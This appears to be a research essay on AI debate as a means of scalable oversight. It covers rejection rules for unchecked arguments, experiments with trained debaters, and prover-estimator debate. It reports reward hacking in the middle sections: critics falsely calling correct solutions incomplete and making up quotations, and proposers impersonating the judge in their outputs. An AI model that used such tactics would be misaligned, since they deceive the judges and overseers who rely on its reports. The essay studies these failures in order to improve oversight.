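Awarding the win to the opponent is the simplest choice. In the experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), the critic's reward is one minus the proposer's, so the critic gains whatever the proposer loses. But an unsupported answer can still be right. Kenton and colleagues note that when the judge rules on the final answer, finding a flaw in the reasoning doesn't settle whether the answer is correct, and the judge may have to work out the answer itself.

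When both sides rely on unchecked arguments, it is also unclear which debater the rule should treat as the opponent. Suppose one debater argues that a treatment works, the other argues that it doesn't, and 20% of arguments like theirs are sound. If we ignore for now that their conclusions conflict, the chance that only the first argument is sound is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, and the chance that only the second is sound is the same. These two chances are equal at any base rate, so the base rate doesn't favor either debater. If a judge rejected the first argument and declared the second debater the winner, its decision would depend only on the order in which it read the arguments.

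Base rates help the judge choose between two arguments only if the arguments belong to classes with different rates. If 30% of arguments in one class are sound and 10% in the other, the first argument is nearly four times as likely as the second to be the only sound one, though most likely neither is sound. If the rates are the same, the judge needs a default answer, as a court has when the prosecution fails to prove its case. "Don't release the program yet" is a reasonable default, but many questions have no default, such as which of two treatments is better.

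The choice of award also affects which answers a proposer learns to give. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. As in the 100-argument model, attacks expose 95% of simple lies and 2% of complex ones. The judge credits simple arguments that nobody refutes and rejects all unchecked complex ones. In the last column, experts study a random 5% of those rejected arguments, always reach the right verdict, and score each argument accordingly. The true answer in the table has no simple argument to support it.

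| Proposer's answer | Average reward if the opponent wins | Average reward if neither side gets anything | Average reward with 5% referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, with a complex argument | −1.00 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| False, with an obfuscated argument | −1.00 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| False, with a simple argument | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

If the opponent wins whenever the judge rejects an argument, the proposer does best by telling a simple lie that might go uncaught. A policy meant to discourage deception would then teach the proposer to give false answers to hard questions. If the proposer may decline to answer for a reward of zero, it would learn to do that instead.

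Giving neither side a reward removes the advantage of the simple lie. But the true answer then earns only 0.02 more than an obfuscated false one, which may be too small a difference for the debaters to learn from. The critic also has a new reason to stall, because it can turn a loss against a true answer into a draw by demanding more detail until the judge's time runs out. To stop debaters from asking the same question forever, Barnes and Christiano made them give up a small part of their score to choose where a debate went next. That penalty might also discourage stalling.

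In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debates that permitted draws did no better than training without a critic. This is only weak evidence against letting the judge declare draws solely for unchecked arguments.

Research on models that answer questions alone suggests how developers should set the rewards. Most influential tests mark answers as right or wrong, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that this rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) includes a rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer, so a model should expect to gain by answering only if it is more than 75% confident. Telling a model about such penalties may not be enough. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that 11 models almost never declined to answer, even when researchers raised the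 stated penalty from 1 to 100. Training on the reward seems to work better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance. If the same holds for debaters, developers would have to penalize false answers during training, since describing the penalty might change little.

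Referral gives the true answer the largest advantage over the obfuscated one, 0.12 in this example, but it takes a lot of expert time. Studying 50 of 1,000 rejected arguments for a week each would take one expert about a year. If the 50 were chosen at random, the work would also give a rough estimate of how many unchecked arguments are sound, which a judge can hardly get any other way. But referral doesn't help with arguments that experts still can't verify after a week.

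All three options favour answers that a proposer can defend briefly, which may make its answers less accurate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a smaller model could check. Its solutions also became easier for people to judge under time pressure, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoided the loss by leaving the solver alone and training a second model to rewrite its solutions. A debater could use such a translator to make a true but badly explained argument easier to check. But grade-school problems have short solutions, and a translator can't shorten an argument that has no short version.

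### Whether the losses are acceptable

Li and colleagues see little wrong with refusing arguments that could fail at any step. They call it a natural restriction when each step relies on fuzzy human judgement, because such arguments deserve suspicion anyway. This view is most convincing when rejecting an argument leaves things safely as they are. If a judge can't verify that a new program is safe to release, the developers can wait, and a few weeks' delay may do much less harm than an undetected security hole.

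But Barnes and Christiano expect many important decisions to depend on large, fragile arguments. Kenton and colleagues list the tasks that most need debate because nobody has an answer key, including open-ended research, difficult value judgements and summaries of long records of an AI agent's actions. If a judge rejects most true answers to questions like these, developers may stop consulting it and use the system's answers anyway, in which case the judge's strictness would not make anyone safer.

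Rejecting an argument can also be risky. Suppose a debater correctly argues that a plan for a power grid will cause a blackout months later, through a long chain of effects. A judge that rejects complex arguments it cannot check would dismiss the warning. Barnes and Christiano wanted debate to reveal consequences like this that models can predict, so dismissing the warning would defeat much of debate's purpose.

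The judge could use a different threshold for warnings. If ignoring a true warning is nine times as bad as heeding a false one, it should heed any warning more than 10% likely to be true. But a dishonest debater could then block almost any good plan with an obfuscated warning. If the judge can check neither the case for the plan nor the warning against it, and both kinds of argument have the same base rate, its decision depends only on which mistake would be worse, so it could have decided without a debate.

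## Testing the rule on debaters trained to win

A judge that rejects unchecked arguments lets critics win by persuading it that nobody has verified the argument, even if they find no error. Five experiments from 2026 suggest how serious this problem could be, although none tests base-rate rejection directly. Their judges decide whether an answer to a maths, programming or puzzle question is correct, without a measured base rate or a separate rule for complex arguments. The experiments show how a judge's readiness to reject changes when debaters learn to win, or simply have a chance to influence the judge.

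They also score answers rather than arguments. A false rejection here means that the judge rejects a correct answer, and a false acceptance means that it accepts a wrong one, whatever the quality of the reasoning.

### A critic that won by calling correct solutions incomplete

In July 2026 a small team reported an experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent with their own. The team trained debaters based on the open model Qwen3-30B using reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour to make it more likely. The proposer solved problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions, and the critic attacked the solution. In a longer version, the proposer replied and the critic then responded. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether the solution was valid and stayed unchanged while the debaters trained.

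The critic learned to claim repeatedly, in strong language, that every solution was incomplete or fell short of a proof, whether or not anything was missing. In the longer debates, it first agreed with the proposer, then called the solution wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. After the first 50 training steps of these debates, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, also became less accurate, but more slowly.

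Base-rate rejection is vulnerable to this kind of attack. Almost every solution leaves out some steps, so a critic can nearly always complain that something remains unproved. A judge that follows the rule might reject the solution because of that complaint. The Llama judge was persuaded by such complaints even without the rule.

Yet the proposer's accuracy on new problems rose during training. With the weak judge, it did better than a proposer trained without a critic, though worse than one rewarded for matching the true answers.

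The proposer can improve even while the judge rejects more correct solutions, because it learns from the difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, so being correct raises the proposer's chance of winning by 50 percentage points. Once the critic has learned its trick, the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. False rejections have risen from 10% to 70%, but a correct solution is still 25 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one. The team also ran eight debates on each question and compared each solution's reward with the average of the eight, so a fall in acceptance that affected all eight equally would cancel out. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, argues more generally that the proposer can improve without the judge becoming more accurate, as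 long as the judge's verdicts are informative on average.

A judge's acceptance gap is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A rejection rule can eliminate this gap for complex arguments but preserve it for simple ones. The proposer would then keep improving at questions with short solutions and learn almost nothing about the others. Its overall accuracy could still rise if most of the test questions had short solutions. The MATH problems did, since their solutions fitted into a few hundred words.

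This evidence is weak because the comparison used a single random seed and the team had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the baseline. Kenton and colleagues add that the untrained model could already solve most of the problems, which they think is why the team limited how long it could reason.

### Limiting critics to 150 words

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and stronger models. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debating roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself and stayed fixed during training. The judge gave eight verdicts on each debate, and the proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in the proposer's favour.

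At its best, the proposer solved 74.7% of new problems after training with a critic, 72.6% after training without one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on an AI judge. The gain of about two percentage points is small, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

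The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak, but without one it fell while the proposer's reward kept rising. The proposer trained without a critic had learned judge hacking, which means exploiting a judge's systematic mistakes to win without being right. One of its tricks was to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, which it did in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by 60%.

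But critics can hack the judge too. In preliminary experiments without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues write in a post about the work that accuracy then collapsed. They stopped this by limiting critics to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing the reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits worked, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The team thinks debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the debaters in some way.

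Such tight limits could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. That would lower the detection probability, so an argument that survived would deserve less trust.

The limits did not make the critic honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Instead, it pointed to steps the proposer had really skipped, which convinced the judge. It also pointed to ambiguities in the question, such as whether a number had to be real, but these seldom convinced the judge. When the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and keeping its replies under 50 words, the critic began to make up quotations and falsely claim that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge often believed it.

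Letting the proposer reply restored accuracy with the weakened judge almost to the level reached with the standard judge. A judge that must rely on base rates is likely to be weak in a similar way, so it should probably consider the proposer's reply before rejecting an argument. But the proposer's replies were not much more informative, and they also used capital letters and accusations.

Kenton and colleagues accept that a critic may lie, comparing it to a defence attorney, and they keep only the proposer's first answer when they deploy the system. That is reasonable if the acceptance gap remains, but it complicates the base-rate calculation, in which no sound argument was refuted. In the earlier example of 1,000 arguments, half of them sound, 95% of the survivors were sound. If attacks also defeat 70% of the sound arguments, 150 sound arguments survive alongside the 25 unsound ones, and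 86% of the survivors are sound. The judge can still trust most survivors, but 350 of the 825 arguments it rejects are sound, so 42% of its rejections are mistakes.

It is hard to tell whether the word limits kept false rejections low. Kenton and colleagues measure the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines right and wrong acceptances and right and wrong rejections into one number. This score stayed stable for much longer with a critic than without one. But if half of all answers are correct, a judge that rejects 10% of the correct ones and accepts 30% of the wrong ones scores about 0.61, and so does a judge with those two rates swapped. The score could therefore stay stable while the judge's errors shifted from false acceptances to false rejections. It also doesn't show whether the judge did worse on long solutions than on short ones.

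In a further experiment, the team rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, which meant defending correct solutions as well as attacking wrong ones. The critic improved slowly, but the same model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when it gave the verdict itself, so the obstacle was probably the judge. An honest debater defending a sound argument to a sceptical judge may have the same trouble.

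### Critics with nothing to gain from lying

Debate did not increase false rejections when the critic was free to agree. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used debaters with no debate training. The critic read the proposer's solution and chose whether to support or oppose it. For comparison, the judge also ruled on solutions that only the proposer had discussed. The table gives mistakes per 100 verdicts.

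| Judge and questions | False acceptances, proposer only | False acceptances, with critic | False rejections, proposer only | False rejections, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 18.3 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, puzzles | 27.7 | 18.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 16.0 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 13.5 | 13.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 13.3 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 7.5 |

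With a critic, the first three judges accepted far fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones. The other two accepted about as many wrong answers as before.

False acceptances look rarer than they are when they are counted as a share of all verdicts. The proposer that Qwen3.5-35B judged was right about 74% of the time, so the 16 false acceptances came from 26 wrong answers. This judge accepted about 61% of wrong answers without a critic and 33% with one.

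The last two judges often summarized the critic's argument instead of checking it. In one debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, incorrectly replied that the program had a special case for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added maths problems and compared the judges' recall (roughly, the share of cases they classify correctly) when the critic was right and when it was wrong.

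| Judge | Recall when the critic was right | Recall when the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 90.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.5% | 52.2% |

Part of the drop probably comes from question difficulty, since critics tend to be wrong on hard questions. But Elasky and colleagues think the judges were likely just accepting the critic's view, despite instructions to check for themselves.

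False rejections therefore stayed low largely because these critics seldom objected to correct answers. They did so in about 1% of the puzzle debates and 3% to 11% of the programming debates. In one case, a critic traced a correct program but left out the line that updated a counter, and it repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out. A critic trained to win would have a reason to object to correct answers constantly, and a judge that sided with it would reject many more of them.

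A commenter questioned how Elasky and colleagues measured the benefit of debate. Their main measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to a judge's performance on correct and on wrong answers. The commenter objected that F1 favours judges who accept and reject in balanced proportions, even if they are guessing. Judges tend to accept more when they hear only the proposer, so the measure might make debate look better than it is.

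The researchers' reply seems to answer the objection. They calculated that a judge guessing at random on code, but accepting as often as the Qwen3.5-35B judge, would score 0.498 with a critic and 0.487 without, a difference of about one point. The real difference was 14 points. Accuracy also rose, by 7.6 percentage points for this judge and by about 11 for each of the two judges on puzzles. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, another name for the acceptance gap, and found significant gains in all five cases where F1 had shown a benefit.

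The same commenter also complained that if the critic may agree with the proposer, it is not much of an adversary, and debate is meant to cope with adversaries. This complaint matters more for base-rate rejection than the first.

The earlier paper by Elasky and colleagues also reports how sceptical instructions affected judges. The original prompt told judges to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before ruling, but also to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Qwen3.5-35B sometimes responded by inventing errors. In one case, both debaters rightly agreed that a program worked, but the judge ruled that it would overwrite the wrong entry in a list, overlooking the line just above that prevents this. Removing these instructions raised the judge's macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.77 when only the proposer spoke, but changed it little when there was a critic. With gpt-oss-20B,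 removing them made the verdicts worse, perhaps partly because the judge then formatted more of its replies badly. A rejection rule that works with one judge may need different wording for another, or may not work with it at all.

### Selecting debaters instead of training them

Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many speeches and selecting the most successful. For each question, it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. It approximated a trained proposer by picking the solution that the judge rated highest out of ten or twenty, and a trained critic by picking the critique that most reduced the judge's confidence in the solution.

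Without a critic, choosing the solutions to programming questions that the judge rated highest increased the judge's approval but made the solutions less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no further difference on average.

If training worked the same way, developers could keep the critic fixed, and it would never learn to exploit a sceptical judge. But in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training with a fixed critic did no better than training without one, and they concluded that the two debaters had to learn together. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main experiments, and its estimates were too noisy to rule out a modest benefit from better critics. Selection also works on one question at a time, so it can't produce a trick that succeeds on every question, such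 as calling all solutions unproved.

One of the selected critiques suggests what sways a judge. The proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network. For three points in a row, starting in the middle, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6 and left the judge 59% confident in the program. The selected critique said that the correct value was 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The formula is wrong, but the correct value is 5, because it takes one move to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge was right to reject the program, but it relied on an incorrect calculation. A critic could get a correct program rejected by stating a wrong calculation just as confidently.

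### Wrong answers that convince a judge told to doubt them

A judge that is too easily convinced may never apply a rejection rule. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on school maths problems with no critic, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length, but hard questions would have a similar effect. If only 20% of answers are correct, the judge can overstate the proposer's accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, and here it did so by about 74.

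Zhou then tried an instruction similar to a rejection rule, telling the judge to solve the problem independently and reject the answer if uncertain. The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, compared with about 89% under the ordinary instructions. Base-rate rejection has the advantage of not depending on the judge's uncertainty. But it applies only to unchecked arguments, so a judge that mistakenly treats an argument as verified won't apply the rule to it.

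Adding more judges helped somewhat, but when Zhou required three models from different families to agree before accepting an answer, they still accepted 55% of the wrong ones.

A rule aimed at long arguments would not have caught these answers either. The wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. In a repeat with a Gemma model, three of five training runs produced the same kind of judge hacking, but the answers in those runs became longer. Length alone therefore seems a poor guide to which arguments a judge should distrust.

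Rewording a judge's prompt can also change how often it rejects without making it better at telling right from wrong. With a strict prompt, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 10% of correct programs and none of the wrong ones. With a more balanced prompt, it accepted 97% of the correct ones and 92% of the wrong ones. The gap between the two rates was 10 points with the strict prompt and 5 with the balanced one. The strict judge rejected nearly everything, so counting only its false acceptances could make it look careful.

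Zhou did find one method that worked, which was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposer's. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, but it could solve about 93% of the problems by itself. On programming questions, the same method made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method is therefore least useful when the judge can't solve the question, which is the usual situation in debate and the one where base-rate rejection would be most needed.

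### A test for a rejection rule

To test base-rate rejection properly, researchers would have to train debaters against a judge that uses it. They would then compare false rejections and false acceptances before and after training, separately for simple and complex arguments.

Researchers testing the rule would need questions with known answers, and would have to hide those answers from the judge and keep them out of training, as Zhou did. The answers also have to be right. When Elasky and colleagues examined a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks, they flagged problems in 646 of them, mostly ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. In the team's earlier debates on these tasks, judges had appeared to accept 90% of wrong answers, and the team traced much of this to problems with the tasks.

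Some of the questions should come with arguments that researchers can check step by step, because a correct answer may rest on an unsound argument. In one maths debate by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer gave the right number and the critic approved the solution without verifying its most important step, so the debate would count as a success if it were graded only against an answer key.

The researchers would then sort the questions by complexity, perhaps by the length of the shortest known solution. This is safer than using the length of the debater's own text, which training may change. They would give the judge too little time to verify the complex arguments, but the researchers would have checked them.

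The experiment should train the proposer alone, the critic alone and both together, in three separate runs. Each run needs a control in which the judge has no rejection rule, to show what training would have done anyway. If false rejections of simple arguments rise when only the critic is trained, the critic has probably learned to make verified arguments look unchecked. If false acceptances rise when only the proposer is trained, the proposer has probably learned to get around the rule.

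This table shows a possible result of training both debaters. The figures are hypothetical and assume 100 sound and 100 unsound arguments of each kind.

| Arguments | False rejections before | False rejections after | False acceptances before | False acceptances after | Acceptance gap before | Acceptance gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 75 points | 85 points |
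| Complex | 40 | 95 | 50 | 4 | 10 points | 1 point |
| Both | 45 | 105 | 70 | 9 | 42.5 points | 43 points |

With the rule, false acceptances fall from 70 to 9, but the judge now rejects 95% of sound complex arguments, so a proposer would gain almost nothing by making one. This change is easy to miss in the totals, because the number of mistakes only falls from 115 to 114 and the overall acceptance gap barely changes.

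If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the trained judge's weighted error on complex arguments is 95 + 9 × 4 = 131. Rejecting every complex argument would give a weighted error of 100, so the judge would do better to ignore these debates and reject them all. The rule would be worth using on complex arguments only if it beat both rejecting them all and the judge without a rule.

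The test would have to be much larger than the table suggests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false rejections from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 sound arguments of that kind at each stage. Several arguments about the same question would add less information than arguments about different questions, because a hard question tends to produce the same mistake repeatedly. Researchers should also remeasure the base rate at several points, since it may change as dishonest debaters adapt to the rule.

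The training must also last long enough. The critic in the July experiment did most of its damage after the first 50 steps, so a shorter test could have missed it.

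## Letting an opponent estimate the doubt

A judge that uses base-rate rejection gets its doubts from past arguments, which may belong to the wrong reference class or come from debaters that have since changed. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in June 2025 and corrected in July 2026, an opponent estimates the doubt anew for each argument. One debater, the prover, defends an answer, as a proposer does. The other, the estimator, replaces the critic but doesn't have to find a flaw. It estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and loses reward if the prover can show that one of these probabilities is wrong.

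Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with reviewing code. A reviewer often can't find a bug but can tell from a program's structure where bugs are likely, and can ask for tests. If the programmer supplies many good tests, the program probably works even if the reviewer has some doubt about each one. If the program is so tangled that neither of them knows where it fails, the reviewer can stay doubtful, and the programmer can't show that any particular doubt is unreasonable.

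### The protocol step by step

Suppose the prover claims that a drug lowers blood pressure, and the estimator gives this a 30% chance of being true. The protocol draws "true" or "false" at random with those odds. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover gets a small starting reward.

The prover then has to say whether the 30% is too low, too high or about right. It also breaks the claim into subclaims, for example one for each trial of the drug. Both debaters know how the subclaims settle the main claim. In this example, the drug works if most of the trials are sound and found an effect.

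The estimator gives a probability for every subclaim and specifies how its doubts depend on one another. The protocol uses these probabilities to draw a true-or-false answer for each trial, then works out what the answers imply about the drug. If the estimator is consistent, the drug should come out as effective in about 30% of draws. Suppose instead that its probabilities for the trials are so high that the drug comes out as effective in 80% of draws. A prover that called the 30% too low earns an average reward proportional to the 50-point gap, and one that called it too high loses the same amount on average. A prover that said "about right" neither gains nor loses.

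Next, the prover chooses one subclaim, ideally the one whose probability it thinks is furthest from the truth, and the debaters repeat the process with that subclaim. After a set number of rounds, they reach a claim simple enough for a human judge to check. The prover must supply the facts behind this claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor them to the path it chose. The game is zero-sum, and the prover's gain or loss depends on how far the estimator's last probability was from the judge's verdict and whether the prover named the right direction.

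The stakes rise from one stage to the next. This is the most the prover can gain at each stage of a three-round debate in which they grow by a factor of four:

| Stage | Probability under test | What the protocol compares it with | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The drug works | The prover's answer | 1/256 |
| Round 1 | The drug works | The estimator's probabilities for the trials | 1/64 |
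| Round 2 | The chosen trial is sound and found an effect | The estimator's probabilities for claims about that trial | 1/16 |
| Round 3 | The chosen claim about the trial | The estimator's probabilities for the facts behind it | 1/4 |
| End | The chosen fact | The judge's verdict | 1 |

The rising stakes protect an honest prover from a lying estimator. An estimator that wrongly doubts the drug must either keep reporting false doubts until the judge exposes them or switch to accurate probabilities that contradict its earlier ones. If the prover's argument is robust enough, the reward the prover receives at that point exceeds its earlier losses.

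### A flaw that neither debater can find

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into 20 subclaims that all have to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. A critic in an ordinary debate would have to guess and would be right 5% of the time. The estimator can say that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 1/20 chance of being the only false one. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the consistency check.

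The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether the estimator's 95% is too low or too high. If it says too low, it is right 19 times in 20 and gains 0.05 each time. But one time in 20 it has chosen the false subclaim and loses 0.95. On average, it gets:

(19/20) × 0.05 − (1/20) × 0.95 = 0

The prover also earns zero on average by saying "too high". If it splits the chosen subclaim into 20 more and hides the possible flaw again, the estimator only has to doubt each new subclaim by 1/400. If each split produces q subclaims, the doubt per subclaim is 1/q after one round and 1/q² after two. The prover can earn more only if it knows something about where the flaw is.

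The estimator also has to model correctly how its doubts about the subclaims depend on each other. If it treated the 20 subclaims as independent, all of them would hold in about 36% of the draws, which would contradict its claim that the conclusion is false.

Both debaters know that an obfuscated argument's conclusion is false, but a base rate leaves this information out. An opponent who estimates the doubt can use it to win, which an ordinary critic can't do.

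### What the protocol guarantees

Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the factor by which the stakes grow, and d the number of rounds. One guarantee, called completeness, covers honest provers. It applies if the prover gives the right answer, can answer every subclaim correctly, and has an argument that is robust enough for the chosen ρ. Then, whatever the estimator does:

honest prover's average reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

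The other guarantee, soundness, limits what dishonest provers can earn. For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that ensures:

prover's average reward ≤ (share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η (eta) is a margin that can be made as small as needed by giving the estimator more computing power. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest prover with robust arguments earns at least 1/256. A prover that answers 20% of questions wrongly earns at most 0.8/256 plus η, so it would do better to be honest.

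Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider the case where the prover chooses a strategy first and the estimator adapts to it. Suppose the prover lacks a robust argument for at most 1% of the questions, and can't answer all the subclaims for at most another 1%. If training gets close enough to the best strategies, the prover is wrong on fewer than 5% of the questions. To approximate this order of moves, they recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover.

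Soundness doesn't require robust arguments. A prover without them may fail to learn the right answers, but it can't earn the full reward by obfuscating. Its average reward would stay below the expected level, so developers could notice that training had failed, provided the estimator had learned to play well.

The estimator may need a lot of computing power. According to the proof, a circuit whose size is proportional to the following is enough, where n is the length of the question and each component of the circuit may consult the prover:

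q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's work as comparable to the prover's, because the estimator's effort grows only in proportion to n if everything else stays fixed. But for ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is about a billion, and with three rounds and a margin of 5% of 1/256, the formula gives about 2.5 billion billion times n. This is an upper limit on the effort, and a trained model might need far less.

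The proof also doesn't provide a way to build the estimator. It starts with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely, then corrects the probabilities whenever the prover could distinguish them from the truth. But each correction requires the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a good enough estimator exists, and training would have to find it.

### How far a small doubt can spread

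Completeness requires an exact form of the stability mentioned earlier. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities can change the main claim's probability by at most ρ × ε, however the errors depend on one another. When ρ is low, the estimator can't cast much doubt on the main claim without substantially doubting at least one subclaim.

In Li and colleagues' example, a majority of published papers settles a claim and two-thirds of them support it, so ρ is 4. The same holds if the papers are studies of a drug. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so an estimator that gives the drug no chance of working must assign those studies an average doubt of at least 25%. If it assigns each a doubt of only 5%, it can lower the probability that the drug works by at most 20 percentage points.

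A conjunction, an argument whose subclaims all have to be true, is much more fragile. Suppose a true claim rests on ten true subclaims, and the estimator falsely says that exactly one of them is wrong. It gives each subclaim only a 10% chance of being wrong, but its estimate implies that the conclusion is certainly false. The parameter is therefore 10, or q for a conjunction of q true subclaims.

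If developers set ρ = 4 and use three rounds, an honest prover earns 1/256 when the estimator agrees with it from the start. The next table shows the minimum doubt the estimator must assign to a single claim at each level if it labels a true answer false but keeps its probabilities consistent.

| | Drug studies at every level (ρ = 4) | Ten necessary subclaims at every level (ρ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
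| Doubt about the main claim | 1 | 1 |
| Doubt after round 1 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| Doubt after round 2 | 1/16 | 1/100 |
| Doubt after round 3 | 1/64 | 1/1,000 |
| Prover's reward after the judge's check | 1/64 | 1/1,000 |

When the argument is stable, the estimator loses 1/64 by doubting the true answer, four times what it would lose by agreeing. When the argument is a conjunction, it loses only 1/1,000 by doubting, so it does better to doubt a true answer. The estimator would give the same probabilities if one of the 1,000 claims at the bottom were false and nobody knew which. The prover would then earn zero on average, so it earns only 1/1,000 more for a sound conjunction than for an obfuscated one. That difference is also the chance that a judge would find the false claim by checking one at random.

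Developers could raise ρ to 10 to cover these conjunctions, but the guaranteed reward would then be 1/10,000, compared with 1/256 for ρ = 4. Splitting the steps into pairs would help somewhat. For a conjunction of 1,024 steps, this gives ρ = 2 but needs ten rounds, so the guaranteed reward is 1/2,048. However the prover splits the argument, the reward shrinks as the number of necessary steps grows.

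The protocol therefore still rejects true arguments that are fragile. Unlike a base-rate rule against long arguments, though, it can accept long arguments that are stable. The prover also needs only one stable argument for an answer, and training should push it towards that one. This may let the judge accept some honest argument trees it would otherwise reject, but not those for claims that depend on every step.

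Separate lines of evidence help less here than in the earlier calculation. Thirty steps arranged as three arguments of ten, each sufficient by itself, have a parameter of 10, compared with 30 for a single chain. The same arrangement made a sound argument far more likely in the earlier calculation, which assumed that the three arguments fail independently. Stability allows for an estimator that treats them as all failing together.

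The 2025 version of the paper showed that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports each human judgement, because a majority vote can then outweigh the errors. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, ask whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence are independent. The debaters can't establish this by asking the judge about each piece separately. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a 2026 forum post, tries to formalize this problem. Its author doesn't work on debate, and nobody who does had checked the argument.

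### The 2026 correction

The 2025 paper's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors. The corrected definition limits errors in marginal probabilities (how likely each subclaim is overall) instead of conditional probabilities (how likely a subclaim is given the answers to earlier ones).

The difference matters when doubts depend on one another. Suppose 30 sound trials all show that a drug works, but the estimator claims there is a 5% chance that they share a fatal fault. It gives each trial a 95% chance of being sound, which is only five points too low. But if the first trial is randomly drawn as unsound, the estimator gives the second no chance of being sound, which is 100 points too low. The original definition covered only estimators whose conditional probabilities were all nearly right,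 so it excluded this one. Yet this estimator can lower the probability that the drug works by five points while its overall probability for each trial is off by no more than five points.

Under the original definition, the error in the main claim had to be smaller than the largest error in a subclaim. The corrected definition lets the error grow by a factor of up to ρ. It can't require the error to shrink, because an estimator can always cast doubt on all the evidence at once. The two guarantees kept their general form, but the honest prover's reward now depends directly on ρ.

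In October 2026, four of the six authors proposed a protocol (Li and colleagues) in which a critic can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive. It covers the same class of stable arguments as prover-estimator debate and has two advantages. Its guarantee holds for each question rather than on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy may depend on the prover's in a complicated way, which makes it harder to learn.

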